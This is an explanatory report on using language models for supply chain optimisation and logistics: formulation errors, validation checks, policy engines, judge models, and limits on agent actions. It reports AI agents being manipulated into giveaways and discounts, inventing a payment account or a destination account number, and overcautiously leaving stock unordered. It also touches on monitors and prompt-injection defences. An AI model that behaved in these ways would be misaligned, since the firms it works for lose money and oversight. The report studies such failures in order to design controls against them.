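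For example, a company needs 100 units. Supplier A charges $4 a unit and has a capacity of 120, and supplier B charges $6 a unit and has a capacity of 100. Normally the company buys all 100 units from A for $400. Then it receives a message that "A can supply only half."

| Meaning of "half" | Limit on A | Bought from A | Bought from B | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of A's capacity | 60 | 60 | 40 | $480 |
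| Half of the order | 50 | 50 | 50 | $500 |

Each plan is optimal for the problem the solver received, but the solver's output doesn't show which problem the supplier meant. The $480 plan looks better only because it assumes more supply.

The two mistakes aren't equally bad, and a more powerful solver won't prevent either. If A meant 60 and the company plans for 50, the company wastes $20. If A meant 50 and the company plans for 60, ten units never arrive, and the company may find out only on delivery day.

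Simchi-Levi and colleagues give a similar example, "Can we utilize factory F better?", where "better" could mean more cheaply, more quickly or more evenly. They suggest training users to ask precise questions or having the system ask for clarification. A simple safeguard would be to show the planner the constraint, such as "A can supply at most 60 units", before the solver runs. Most planners would notice a wrong number there more easily than in a finished plan.

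### Editing a model, writing one, or writing code to keep

In the coffee example, engineers had already built a working model, and GPT-4 only had to change a line of it. Language models can also write a whole formulation from a description, or write reusable software that then runs without them. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) calls that last approach "tool-creating".

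| Hand-over | What the language model writes | How often it writes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | A small change to an existing formulation | For every question | The change means something else |
| Formulating | The variables, objective, constraints and code | For every new problem | A rule is missing or wrong |
| Making a tool | A rule or algorithm that people test before use | Once | The tool fails on cases outside the tests |

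Formulating an optimisation model is much harder than editing one. *Large Language Models in Operations Research* (Wang and Li, 2025) divides formulation into five steps: understanding the problem, identifying its elements, assembling the mathematics, turning that into code, and running and correcting the code. A mistake in an early step carries through to the end. Simchi-Levi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technology could model simple supply chains but could not reliably model a complex industrial one, and that tools to validate a complete generated model did not yet exist.

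### Scores on new formulations

IndustryOR is a set of 100 industry problems described in words. The language model writes a formulation and code, the solver runs it, and the answer counts as correct if the final cost or profit matches the answer key.

Faulty answer keys probably account for many of the failures reported in older papers. In *OptiMind*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had experts review the test and found that 50% of its items needed correction or clarification. They also cleaned two similar tests, where the shares were 51% and 41%. The same 20-billion-parameter model, used in the same way, scored 40–60% on the original tests and 70–90% on the cleaned ones.

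Even after a test has been cleaned, a model's score can vary by 16 points depending on who cleaned it. GPT-5 scored 83% on Zhang and colleagues' version of IndustryOR, but between 67% and 70% on versions cleaned by three other groups. The groups may have kept different problems, missed different errors or interpreted vague sentences differently.

Small models do worse than large ones but improve a lot with help. In an undergraduate dissertation, *Large Language Model enabled Mathematical Modeling*, Zhang (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 alone and then had it review its own work. In *SemOPT*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to judge whether code matched the problem, and used its scores to guide a search through possible formulations. In *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) let a small model write out its formulation,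 run the code and revise both.

| Model | Source | Unaided | With help |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Zhang | 37% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | Zhang and colleagues | 83% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | Zhou and colleagues | 47.6% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Luo and colleagues | 27.5% | 47.2% |

The rows aren't comparable because the studies used different versions of the test. Zhou and colleagues' percentages appear to be based on 42 problems, not 100, so a few lucky answers could shift them noticeably. GPT-5's help consisted of hints from human experts and four chances to revise. A different set of hints, generated by software, cut its first-attempt score from 83% to 66%. GPT-5 is well over a year old, and current models may do considerably better.

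Real logistics problems are much longer than test questions. According to *OR-LLM-Bench*, frontier models can usually work out the general structure of a large problem but struggle to attach big tables of numbers to the right variables. Past a certain length, they also abruptly stop keeping variables and constraints consistent with each other. For GPT-5 nano, a very small model, this happened at only about 2,000 tokens on one task. A firm can avoid much of this by having ordinary code load the numbers from its database, as OptiGuide does.

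### Code that runs and solves the wrong problem

Zhou and colleagues distinguish errors that stop the code or make the problem unsolvable from errors in meaning, where the code runs and returns a number but misrepresents the problem. The second kind was more common on IndustryOR. After three rounds of reviewing its own work, the model had fixed 66.7% of the first kind but only 21.4% of the second. That makes sense, because a wrong constraint doesn't produce an error message the way a crash does.

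*ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme figures, from tests of models on 190 retail planning problems with many interacting constraints. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote code that the solver could solve 91.1% of the time, but only 0.5% of its formulations, or one in 190, were correct. Peran and colleagues report 72.1% and 22.6% for Claude Opus.

ReLoop also includes a method for repairing code, which raised the share of the strongest model's code that ran from 72.1% to 100% and the share that was correct from 22.6% to 31.1%. *ReLoop* presents both as improvements, but the share of problems with code that ran and gave a wrong answer also rose, from about 50% to 69%. For a firm that acts on whatever the solver returns, some of those repairs made things worse, because code that had failed to run now returned a wrong answer.

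*NLData2Opt* (2026) found the same pattern when the language model had to work out the inputs from data files as well as text. The optimisation models it generated compiled more often than they produced the right final value.

Many of the errors are mundane. Zhang and colleagues found models swapping the signs for stock coming in and going out, leaving out capacity limits, and requiring whole numbers where fractions were fine. *OptArgus* (2026) lists others, including reversed inequalities and limits set at the wrong level of aggregation. For example, a limit of 20 trucks a day at each dock is very different from 20 a day for the whole warehouse, but either is easy to write and will run.

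Other errors come from plausible but mistaken reasoning. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a language model had to plan shipments of medicines from regions with a surplus to regions with a shortage. It ruled out shipments between two surplus regions because it assumed they would only add cost. But going through an intermediate region was sometimes cheaper than the direct route, so the problem it gave the solver excluded the best plan.

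A correct final number doesn't prove that the formulation is right, either. Peran and colleagues describe research in which a formulation reached the true optimal value with only half of the real constraints. In the "half" example, leaving out supplier B's capacity of 100 units doesn't change the $480 cost, because B only has to provide 40. But if demand rises to 200 the next month and A can still provide only 60, the faulty formulation orders 140 units from B, which can make only 100.

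It is hard to say how often a formulation that gives the right final value is itself wrong. Zhang and colleagues checked 30 randomly chosen formulations from their own model that gave the right value, and all 30 were correct. But finding no errors in a sample of 30 is still compatible with a true error rate of nearly 10%.

### Testing a formulation without the answer

A logistics firm has no known correct answers to compare against, but one way to find a bad formulation is to change the numbers and check whether the solution changes sensibly. ReLoop sets a number to an extreme, such as cutting a capacity to almost nothing, and solves the problem again. If the total barely changes, ReLoop treats this as a sign that the constraint is missing.

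This kind of threshold test can flag a correct formulation, because some constraints don't affect the current plan. In the example above, cutting B's capacity from 100 to 90 changes nothing, and if A could supply everything, B's capacity could fall to zero without any effect. When Li and Hai (2026) tried such a test on correct formulations in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, it flagged 54.9% of them. These tests also miss many errors. In *ORSMT* (2026), a formal check rejected 1,905 generated outputs, including 1,114 that allowed decisions they should have ruled out. ReLoop's tests gave a verdict on 1,109 of those 1,114 and passed 1,090.

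Li and Hai use tests that every correct formulation must pass. A bigger budget can never make the best plan worse. If the only costs come from meeting demand, zero demand must cost zero. If the plan can work without a supplier, making that supplier prohibitively expensive must have the same effect as banning it. If two suppliers play the same role, swapping all their numbers must leave the total unchanged. A formulation that fails any of these tests is wrong, so no one has to choose a threshold.

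The tests flagged none of the correct formulations and caught 56.1% of the core errors the researchers had planted. Testing a formulation takes about 25 solver runs, which together took 0.014 seconds. The tests partly fill the gap that Simchi-Levi and colleagues described in 2025, though passing them does not prove that a formulation is correct.

The tests are guaranteed to raise no false alarms only if each number in the text is correctly labelled as a capacity, a price and so on. Outside the laboratory, a language model has to do this labelling. Li and Hai examined the flags raised on generated formulations that had the right final value, and traced only 23.2% of these flags to real defects in the structure. Most of the others came from bad labels.

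A number that is wrong by a constant factor is also very hard to catch. If kilograms and pounds are mixed up, for example, the formulation still responds in the right direction to every change, so only the swapping test can expose the mistake, and only when there is a comparable item to swap with. Both meanings of "half" would probably pass, because in either version more capacity never raises the cost and more demand never lowers it.

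A generated optimisation model can also seem correct when a firm tests it alone, but behave wrongly once another party's incentives affect the outcome. *OptiLoop* (2026) therefore runs each generated model through a short coordination exercise with a fixed counterpart. Rule checks on the finished plan can catch some of the remaining errors, such as an order above a supplier's known maximum.

### Code that the model writes once

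A firm can avoid translating every request by having the language model write a tool in advance. The ordering rule in the previous section is one such tool. Google's AlphaEvolve applies this approach on a larger scale. Language models propose changes to a program, software scores each version, and the better ones are changed further. Peran and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve produced a scheduling rule that Google deployed in Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to its machines.

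This gives people time to read the code, run it on a year of past orders and fix it before using it on real shipments. After that, no prompt or model update can change the rule, and the language model's randomness affects only the search for it. That search can be very unreliable. An earlier system, FunSearch, found one of its best-known mathematical results in only 4 of 140 runs. Failed runs are acceptable, though, because a firm needs only one good rule.

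The firm loses the solver's guarantee. A solver can certify that no better plan exists for the formulation it received, whereas a generated rule is supported only by its test results. Peran and colleagues note that the successes so far are mostly in problems where software can score an attempt quickly and reliably, such as packing, routing and scheduling. A rule that worked well on last year's orders could also do badly after the firm opens a new warehouse, and it won't raise an error when that happens. The approach suits recurring decisions and is little use for handling a one-off message about a supplier that can provide only half of an order.

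### When the model supplies the solver's numbers

A design can use a solver and still leave the important choices to the language model. In *Reliable LLM-Powered Decision Engines for Large-Scale Supply Chain Operations*, Jingar (2026) proposes a system for forecasting, stock, transport and disruptions, and states that the solver "makes all the final decisions". The language model may only suggest priorities, constraints, notes on the situation and parameter changes. Fixed rules turn these suggestions into numbers, and software checks that the numbers stay within set limits.

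The paper's own algorithm gives the model a bigger role than that. The language model also forecasts demand, $\widehat{D}_t$, and the forecast goes straight into the cost that the solver minimises:

$$J(A)=\sum_t \Big[c_{\text{hold}}\max(I_t+a_t-\widehat{D}_t,\,0)+c_{\text{trans}}\,a_t+c_{\text{short}}\max(\widehat{D}_t-I_t-a_t,\,0)\Big]$$

Here $I_t$ is the stock on hand and $a_t$ is the order. Suppose a warehouse has 20 units in stock and running out costs more than transport. For a single period with no other limits, the cheapest order is the forecast minus the stock, so the solver orders 80 units if the model forecasts 100 and 130 if it forecasts 150. Although the solver makes the final decision, it only subtracts the stock from the model's forecast. The algorithm also lets the model infer risk factors, which enter the objective.

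A safety filter is supposed to remove risky actions before the solver chooses. Its score is

$$RSK(A_i)=\lambda_1\,\mathrm{Var}(\widehat{D}_t)+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{Impact}(R)$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(\widehat{D}_t)$ is the uncertainty of the forecast and $\mathrm{Impact}(R)$ is the cost of current disruptions. The uncertainty comes from the forecasting step as well, so an overconfident forecast lowers the risk score and makes the filter more lenient. There is an even stranger problem. The action $A_i$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side at all. As written, an order for 80 units and an order for 8,000 get the same score in the same week, and the filter must pass both or reject both.

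The title refers to "performance guarantees", but the results include a risk violation rate of 2.1%. That is lower than the rival systems' 9.3% and 6.7%, but most people would not call it a guarantee. Jingar doesn't explain the violations. They might reflect actual demand that differed from the forecast, since the design allows a small probability of running out. The conclusion describes the architecture as working "without formal guarantees", which may be a slip for "with".

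The comparison is weak evidence. It is a simulation, and the paper doesn't give the size of the simulated network, the number of runs or the name of the language model. The two rivals are a text-mining workflow for supply chain finance and a framework for building reliable retail software, neither of which is an obvious competitor for planning stock and transport. Jingar reports a 14.6% reduction in total cost but doesn't test the same solver with an ordinary statistical forecast, so the language model may have contributed most of the saving or none of it.

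To truly separate the language model's reasoning from execution, a firm would have to trace the source of each number in the solver's input. It could take the forecast from conventional forecasting software and let the language model adjust it only for specific events, such as a port closure, and by no more than a fixed percentage. Jingar's limits on parameters are a step in that direction, but if the limit on the forecast is 200, a mistaken forecast of 150 still goes through, and the solver orders 50 units too many.

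## What can automatic checks catch before a proposal reaches the live system?

A limit on a forecast, like any range check, can catch only numbers outside the range. Every automatic check misses some errors, so a validation layer usually combines several kinds of check.

A check takes three inputs: the proposal $p$, the current state of the firm's records $s$, and the firm's policy $\pi$. It returns one of three results:

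$$c(p, s, \pi) \in \{\text{accept},\ \text{reject},\ \text{escalate}\}$$

One rejection stops the proposal. If no check rejects it but at least one escalates it, the proposal goes to a person. If no check rejects or escalates it, it goes to execution. The same proposal can get a different result an hour later if the records or the policy have changed.

*Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running agents, defines its permission decision in almost the same way and calls the results allow, prompt and deny. The software applies the strictest safety rules before the ordinary ones, so that a broad permission can't override a narrow ban.

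### The checks in order

Firms can start with the checks that need the least data. Checking a date's format requires only the proposal, while checking whether a truck can make the delivery requires data from several systems. The errors in this table are illustrative.

| Check | An error it catches | An error it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Format and type | "Tuesday" in a field that needs an eight-digit date | A well-formed date in the wrong week |
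| Existence of customers, sites and contracts | A contract number that isn't in the ERP system | The customer's other Atlanta warehouse |
| Units and ranges | A load of 307,100 pounds for one trailer | 15,000 kilograms entered as 15,000 pounds |
| Business and legal rules | Hazardous goods offered to a carrier without a permit | The contract's rush rate for a load that isn't urgent |
| Current shipment state | A new pickup time for a truck that has already left | A cancellation when the truck has left but nobody has updated the status |
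| Physical feasibility | 30 unstackable pallets in a trailer with room for 26 | A delivery that is perfectly possible but that the customer didn't ask for |

A feasibility check can be a simple sum or a simulation of the whole warehouse for a day. A simulation might show that 15 trucks would arrive within an hour at six docks that can't unload them fast enough. It would miss the problem if it used an unloading time of 20 minutes and the real time was 50.

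Checks compare a proposal with what is allowed. A model that misreads an email usually still proposes something allowed, so the checks miss the error. Nearly every value in the last column, for example, could have been right for some other order. If the records are wrong, checks that rely on them will pass the mistake too.

### 1,200 bottles or 1,200 cases

Suppose a customer emails an order for 1,200 bottles of shampoo, which the supplier sells in cases of 12. The right entry is 100 cases, but the model writes 1,200 cases, which is 14,400 bottles.

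The quantity is a whole number and "case" is a valid unit, so the order passes the format check. The customer, product and contract all exist. The quantity is below the supplier's ceiling of 2,000 cases per order. The customer's credit covers the bill, the order is still open and the warehouse has 20,000 bottles in stock. At 60 cases per pallet, the order fills 20 pallets, which fit in one trailer.

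Only a comparison with the customer's usual demand reveals the mistake. This customer has ordered between 1,000 and 1,500 bottles a week for the past year, so a rule that escalates any order above three times the usual quantity would stop this one. The rule should escalate the order rather than reject it, because the customer might be stocking up for a promotion. However, the rule can't assess a new customer's first order, and it would accept 2,100 bottles if the model had swapped the first two digits.

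### Copying values instead of generating them

A firm can prevent some of these errors by not letting the model write the value. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that turned logs from industrial shifts into structured summaries. At first, a model wrote each summary in one step. Every output was valid JSON, a standard format for structured data, so a format check alone would have passed them all, but none had content in all the required sections.

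The engineers then listed every output field in a spreadsheet and checked whether its value already existed in the input. More than half of the fields, including times, record numbers and severity levels, repeated values from the input. The engineers turned the spreadsheet into a register that marks each field as copied by software or left to the model.

The model now answers only narrow questions, such as which category a record belongs to, and attaches the record's number to each answer. Ordinary code builds the output from the source records and adds only the fields the register leaves to the model. If the model supplies its own value for a copied field, the code keeps the source value and logs the difference.

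The share of complete summaries rose from 0% to 47%. All the remaining failures came from shifts in which the operator had logged no system conditions, so the engineers had the software record that it had checked for conditions and found none. That and similar fixes brought the share to 100%. These figures come from a small test on synthetic logs. They measure completeness, and a complete summary can still put an event in the wrong category.

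In freight, a register like this would let software copy the contract number and the site's address from the firm's records. It would help less with the shampoo order, which arrived as free text and has to be interpreted. If the customer had sent the order by EDI, software could have copied the quantity and unit from separate fields.

### Rules that the model can't change

A firm that puts its business rules in the prompt relies on the model to apply them every time. It can instead use a policy engine, separate software that reads rules written as code and decides whether each tool call may go ahead. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, announced one in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). According to its documentation (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*), the engine checks every request that goes through a gateway between the agent and its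 tools, and logs each decision. It can't check calls that bypass the gateway.

AWS's engine uses a language called Cedar. An illustrative freight rule might look like this:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"TenderLoad",
  resource
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "dispatch" &&
  context.input.weightLb <= 45000
};
```

It permits a tender only if the user works in dispatch and the load weighs at most 45,000 pounds. The engine refuses anything that no rule permits.

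The role condition is more trustworthy than the weight condition because the role comes from the user's login, which the model can't alter, while the model supplies the weight. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* makes this distinction for a rule about bulk discounts, and notes that the engine will reject any value outside the limits. The engine will also accept a false weight within those limits, such as 15,000 pounds for a load that weighs 33,000. A safer design would take the weight from the order record.

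Formal verification doesn't remove this problem. In *VeriGuard* (2025), software verifies each policy's code, but at run time a language model fills in the values that the code tests.

Cedar has no loops, so other software can analyse its rules mathematically before anyone uses them. AWS's analysis can find a rule that never permits anything because it requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum". It can also find a rule that permits every order because it covers quantities of 100 or more as well as quantities below 100. It can't detect that a rule for hazardous goods is missing. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes the same limit in its own coded rules, which give consistent decisions but don't prove that the policy is complete.

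### Rules about sequences of calls

Cedar checks each call separately, so it can miss errors that only show up across several calls. HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) gives the example of an agent that looks up a customer, makes up a different account number and sends money to it. Each call would pass on its own. A freight agent could similarly look up the right warehouse and then book the load to a different one that also exists.

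In the summer of 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier calls. AWS's *Temporal policies* includes a rule that allows a sale of shares only if an approval for the same stock and number of shares came within the previous hour. Other rules can count calls or keep a running total.

Rules that govern sequences of tool calls are easy to get wrong. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes three transfers of $2,000 that arrive at the same moment under a cap of $5,000. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed yet. A rule that adds up requested transfers refuses the third. The two rules differ by a single word. Three truck bookings sent in parallel would expose the same fault. Cedar's analysis tools don't work on these rules, so they can't catch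 such mistakes in advance.

The rules also apply only within a single session, and the software that calls the gateway determines when a session begins. If a firm opened a new session for every email, its daily spending limit would apply to each email separately instead of to the day's total.

### What enforcement achieved in tests

Researchers have measured this kind of enforcement mostly on τ²-bench, in which an agent handles customer requests for a simulated airline or online shop under a written policy. Cancelling a ticket raises similar questions to cancelling a shipment, though the benchmark doesn't cover freight.

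*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) used four short checks written by hand. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a 26-billion-parameter model to extract the rules from the policy document. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) made the agent write a plan that software could verify, and then also checked each call.

| Study | Agent's task | Measure | Without checks | With checks |
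|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | Airline | Tasks completed correctly | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Yu, Kim and Choi | Airline | State-changing calls that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Yu, Kim and Choi | Shop | State-changing calls that broke the policy | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| He and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | Airline | Violations in 50 tasks | 11 | 0 |
| He and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | Shop | Violations in 114 tasks | 17 | 0 |

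The airline's simulated tools carry out any well-formed command, even if it violates policy. In 78% of the failures that Reddy and colleagues observed, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error. The agent in the table was GPT-4o mini, a very old model. With GPT-5.2, the same checks raised the success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%, although the researchers ran that test only once and call the result suggestive.

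Each check reads the database instead of relying on the customer's claims. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the checks solved the task in all 16 attempts, and agents without them solved it at most once in 16.

The checks varied widely in accuracy. The cancellation check was right all 161 times it blocked a call, but the baggage check blocked 42 calls and should have allowed 40 of them. The checks did not help in the shop, where the tools already reject most forbidden commands. The success rate there fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be chance. A logistics firm would therefore gain more from these checks in a TMS that accepts any well-formed tender than in purchasing software that already enforces approvals.

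Writing rules by hand is slow, but rules that a model extracts need checking too. In Yu, Kim and Choi's study, 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% of those for the shop had structural defects. One rule required the agent to authenticate the customer before taking any action, which blocked the two lookups needed for authentication. The freight equivalent would be a rule requiring the agent to confirm the rate before opening the order that contains it. Ordinary code caught these defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their inputs.

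The fall to 2.6% coincided with a drop in the airline agent's state-changing calls, from 353 without the rules to 116 with them. The agent still completed more tasks with the rules, presumably because many of the changes it no longer made were mistakes.

In a system by He and colleagues, the agent must write its plan as a kind of flowchart before it calls any tool. A program verifier then tests every path. In their example, a plan to cancel a booking checks that the customer booked less than 24 hours ago, but not whether they have already flown. The verifier rejects the plan and the agent has to repair it. During execution, a monitor tests each call against the same rules, in case the agent departs from the plan.

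The zeros in the table are unsurprising because the monitor blocks exactly the violations that the researchers count, and the researchers corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The completion rates are more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 90.4% of the shop's tasks without a violation, compared with 46.5% for the best alternative. Nearly one task in ten still failed without breaking any rule.

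The monitor prevented most of the violations. For GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, verifying the plan cut violations only from 13 to 10, and adding the monitor eliminated the rest. The plan mainly helped the agent find another way to continue after a blocked call.

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to logistics, with a benchmark that includes a manual for buying hardware. Its checks require an agent to look at the inventory before assigning a warehouse picker, and forbid a purchase order for an item in stock. A language model writes the checks and, separately, a description of the whole procedure. A solver then searches for sequences of calls that one version allows and the other forbids. It can't detect a mistake that the model makes in both versions, such as misreading a paragraph of the manual the same way twice.

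### Checking an explanation

A proposal can satisfy every rule and still be based on a wrong diagnosis. If an agent attributes late deliveries to a driver shortage when the cause was a surge in orders at one warehouse, it may hire carriers that the firm doesn't need.

*Causally Grounded LLM Attribution Agents for High-Dynamic Logistics Systems* (Li, 2026) restricts the possible diagnoses with a causal graph, a map of which events can cause which others. A separate calculation estimates how much each cause contributed, and the language model turns the result into an explanation and a suggested response.

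Li validated the main components on synthetic data. The model built on the graph had a macro F1 score of 0.753 out of 1. The F1 score for each cause combines the share of diagnoses of that cause that were right with the share of its real cases that the model found, and macro F1 is the average across all causes. The model beat a random forest (a standard statistical classifier) and simple rules of thumb that didn't use the graph. In a separate test, giving language models the full causal information raised their accuracy by 20 to 35 percentage points, and smaller models gained the most.

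Removing a single link from the graph significantly reduced accuracy. The graph therefore contributed to the accuracy, but a firm would depend on somebody drawing it correctly. Li leaves tests on real operational data to future work.

### Asking a second model

Some rules are hard to write as code. For example, whether a customer agreed to a higher rate may depend on the wording of three emails. *PolicyGuard* (2026) gives such judgements to a second language model, which reads the whole conversation and passes or blocks each call that would change a record. When it blocks a call, it names the missing step.

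This is slower than running code. When Yu, Kim and Choi rebuilt PolicyGuard for comparison, their simulations took 74% longer on average, while their own coded rules took microseconds per decision. *ToolGuardian* reports encouraging results with a model as the checker, but ordinary software had first reduced each case to structured facts.

*Flowr* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate arrangement, built as a proof of concept with a large supermarket chain. When an agent works out a purchase order, several specialised models based on Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen each answer the same prompt. Another model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, compares the answers and writes the final order for a manager to approve.

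The prompt contains the budget, the maximum quantities, and a rule to flag any product whose demand is more than 40% above its recent average. This kind of check would have caught the shampoo order. A separate prompt for truck plans contains the load limits and delivery windows. In a layered design, ordinary code would test all of these. Flowr leaves them to the model, and a model that overlooks a limit may also fail to flag it. Since GPT-OSS writes a new order instead of passing or blocking an existing one, the manager is the next check on its work.

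Supply chain managers in Bandara and colleagues' study rated the purchase orders 4.7 out of 5 and the truck plans 4.6. The study also reports routes 16% shorter than manual planning. Its sample plan compares 185 km with a manual baseline of 221 km, but the inputs listed in the prompt don't include a manual plan, so it's unclear where the baseline came from. The study didn't test one model alone on the same orders, so the results don't show whether the extra models caught anything.

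### Why several models can protect little better than one

Suppose each of two checkers misses 15% of wrong proposals. If the misses are independent, both checkers miss only 2.25%. But independence means that a proposal that gets past one checker is no more likely than any other to get past the second. If $m$ is the miss rate and $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses, the share that gets past both is

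$$m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

Out of 200 wrong proposals, between four and five get past both checkers when $\rho$ is 0, about 17 when it is 0.5, and 30 when it is 1, because the second checker then catches nothing that the first one missed.

Language models are trained on much of the same text, and in a system like Flowr they also read the same prompt, so their answers are likely to be somewhat correlated. If a supplier writes that it can provide "only half" and five models all take this to mean half of its capacity, their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

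In one comparison, He et al. had a second copy of the agent's own model judge each action before the agent took it. The study wasn't designed to measure shared errors, but this comparison is relevant to them. The table shows the number of policy violations.

| Model | Airline, no judge | Airline, with judge | Shop, no judge | Shop, with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29 | 23 | 25 | 28 |
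| Gemini 3 Flash | 25 | 25 | 13 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 23 | 16 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 11 | 17 | 16 |

Across all four models, the judge reduced airline violations from 93 to 82. AgentSpec, an existing system of coded rules, reduced them to 50. The judge did better on a separate set of computer tasks, where it cut GPT-5.4-mini's violations from 42 to 16. These results are only suggestive evidence of shared errors, because a judge that was simply bad at the job would produce similar numbers. The models also ran with little reasoning and had one attempt per task.

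A second checker is more useful if it relies on different information. The demand check on the shampoo order uses the customer's past purchases, not the email, so it can't misread "bottles" as "cases" the way a second model reading the email could.

### 10,000 proposals

As an invented example, suppose a firm's model makes 10,000 proposals, of which 2% are wrong, and the checks flag 85% of the wrong ones and 3% of the good ones. People would have to review 464 flagged proposals, 294 of them good, and the checks would miss 30 wrong ones.

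| | Wrong | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and sent to a person | 170 | 294 | 464 |
| Passed to execution | 30 | 9,506 | 9,536 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of every 10,000 proposals, 200 are wrong. The checks flag 170 of these for review and miss 30, which reduces the error rate among automatically executed proposals from 2% to about 0.3%. The 30 missed proposals take effect without review, and a reviewer may approve some of the 170 by mistake. The checks also flag 3% of the 9,800 good proposals, or 294, so most of the review queue is false alarms.

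A better model makes this imbalance worse. If only 0.5% of proposals were wrong, the same checks would send about 341 proposals to people, and about 42 of those, or one in eight, would be wrong.

Stricter checks also lengthen the review queue. If the firm went back to the original model and tightened its checks until they flagged 95% of the wrong proposals and 10% of the good ones, 10 wrong proposals would get through instead of 30. But people would review 1,170 proposals instead of 464, or about 35 extra reviews for each additional error caught.

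## How are the actions open to a model limited?

In the example of 10,000 proposals, between 10 and 30 wrong ones got past the checks. The harm they do depends on which actions the model could propose. A wrong draft email wastes a minute of somebody's time, but a wrong payment may be impossible to recover. Firms therefore limit the actions open to the model, so that an error nobody catches is small or reversible.

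### A shop with few limits

Project Vend shows what can happen without such limits. In the first phase, described in 2025, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The model chose the stock, set the prices, ordered from a wholesaler (Andon Labs posing as one) and dealt with customers over Slack.

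The shop lost money. The steepest loss came from metal cubes, which became a craze among the staff after a joke request for tungsten. The model quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, bought a lot of them and offered them for less than it had paid. Customers also talked it into issuing discount codes, and it gave some goods away, including a tungsten cube. For a while it told people to pay into an account it had made up. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of Scottish soft drink, which sells online for $15 a pack.

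Fixed limits can prevent several of these mistakes without any judgement. A checkout that rejects any price below cost would have stopped the losses on cubes, and software that fills in the payment account from a settings page would have ruled out the invented account. Limits would not have prevented the soft drink mistake, because they can't make a model accept a good offer.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that phase two used newer models (Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5) and better tools. The stock system now always showed what each item had cost. The model got customer records, a browser for comparing suppliers, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering. It still could not pay for anything itself, so a person had to make every purchase. New instructions required it to check the price and delivery time before answering a request. Prices rose, quoted delivery times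 got longer, and weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared.

Anthropic counts the procedures among the most useful changes. But the model, tools and instructions all changed during the same period, and the staff grew tired of haggling, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

Adding a second model as "CEO" helped little. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both of those give up all the revenue from a sale. The CEO refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the January price of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts.

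Later experiments produced similar stories. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated the vending agent into giving away its entire stock. The agent at Andon Labs' San Francisco shop bought too many candles, according to the headline of Bloomberg Law's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs on an agent that ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. Andon Labs then moved the café from Google's Gemini to GPT-5.5. When a reporter visited for Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), the agent was checking stock down to the box and most of the menu was unavailable. A quantity limit might have prevented the egg order, but it can't make up for orders that an overcautious model fails to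 place.

### Narrow tools and separate credentials

A tool called `update_shipment` can change anything about a shipment, so other software has to inspect every call to see whether it edits a note or moves a delivery appointment. *How Would You Architect an AI-Native TMS* proposes replacing this tool with narrow operations such as `find_customer_contract`, `calculate_rate` and `draft_load`. Looking up a contract doesn't change any data, and drafting a load doesn't move any freight. The model gets no tool for committing a rate, changing an appointment, marking freight as delivered, approving an extra charge or paying a carrier.

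*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a stricter version, in which the model only translates a request into predefined tool calls and never sees the results, so text hidden in them can't influence it. This would work for a question like "Where is my truck?" but not for a task that requires the model to compare last month's loads before drafting a new one.

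Even a narrow tool that sounds harmless can do damage through what the model writes with it. For example, if software automatically sends the drafts from `draft_customer_message`, the model can promise a customer a refund.

Narrow tools also give little protection unless the model's software and the execution service have separate credentials, as Yu and colleagues call for. The model's software needs an account that can only read records and save drafts, while the execution service uses another that can book and pay.

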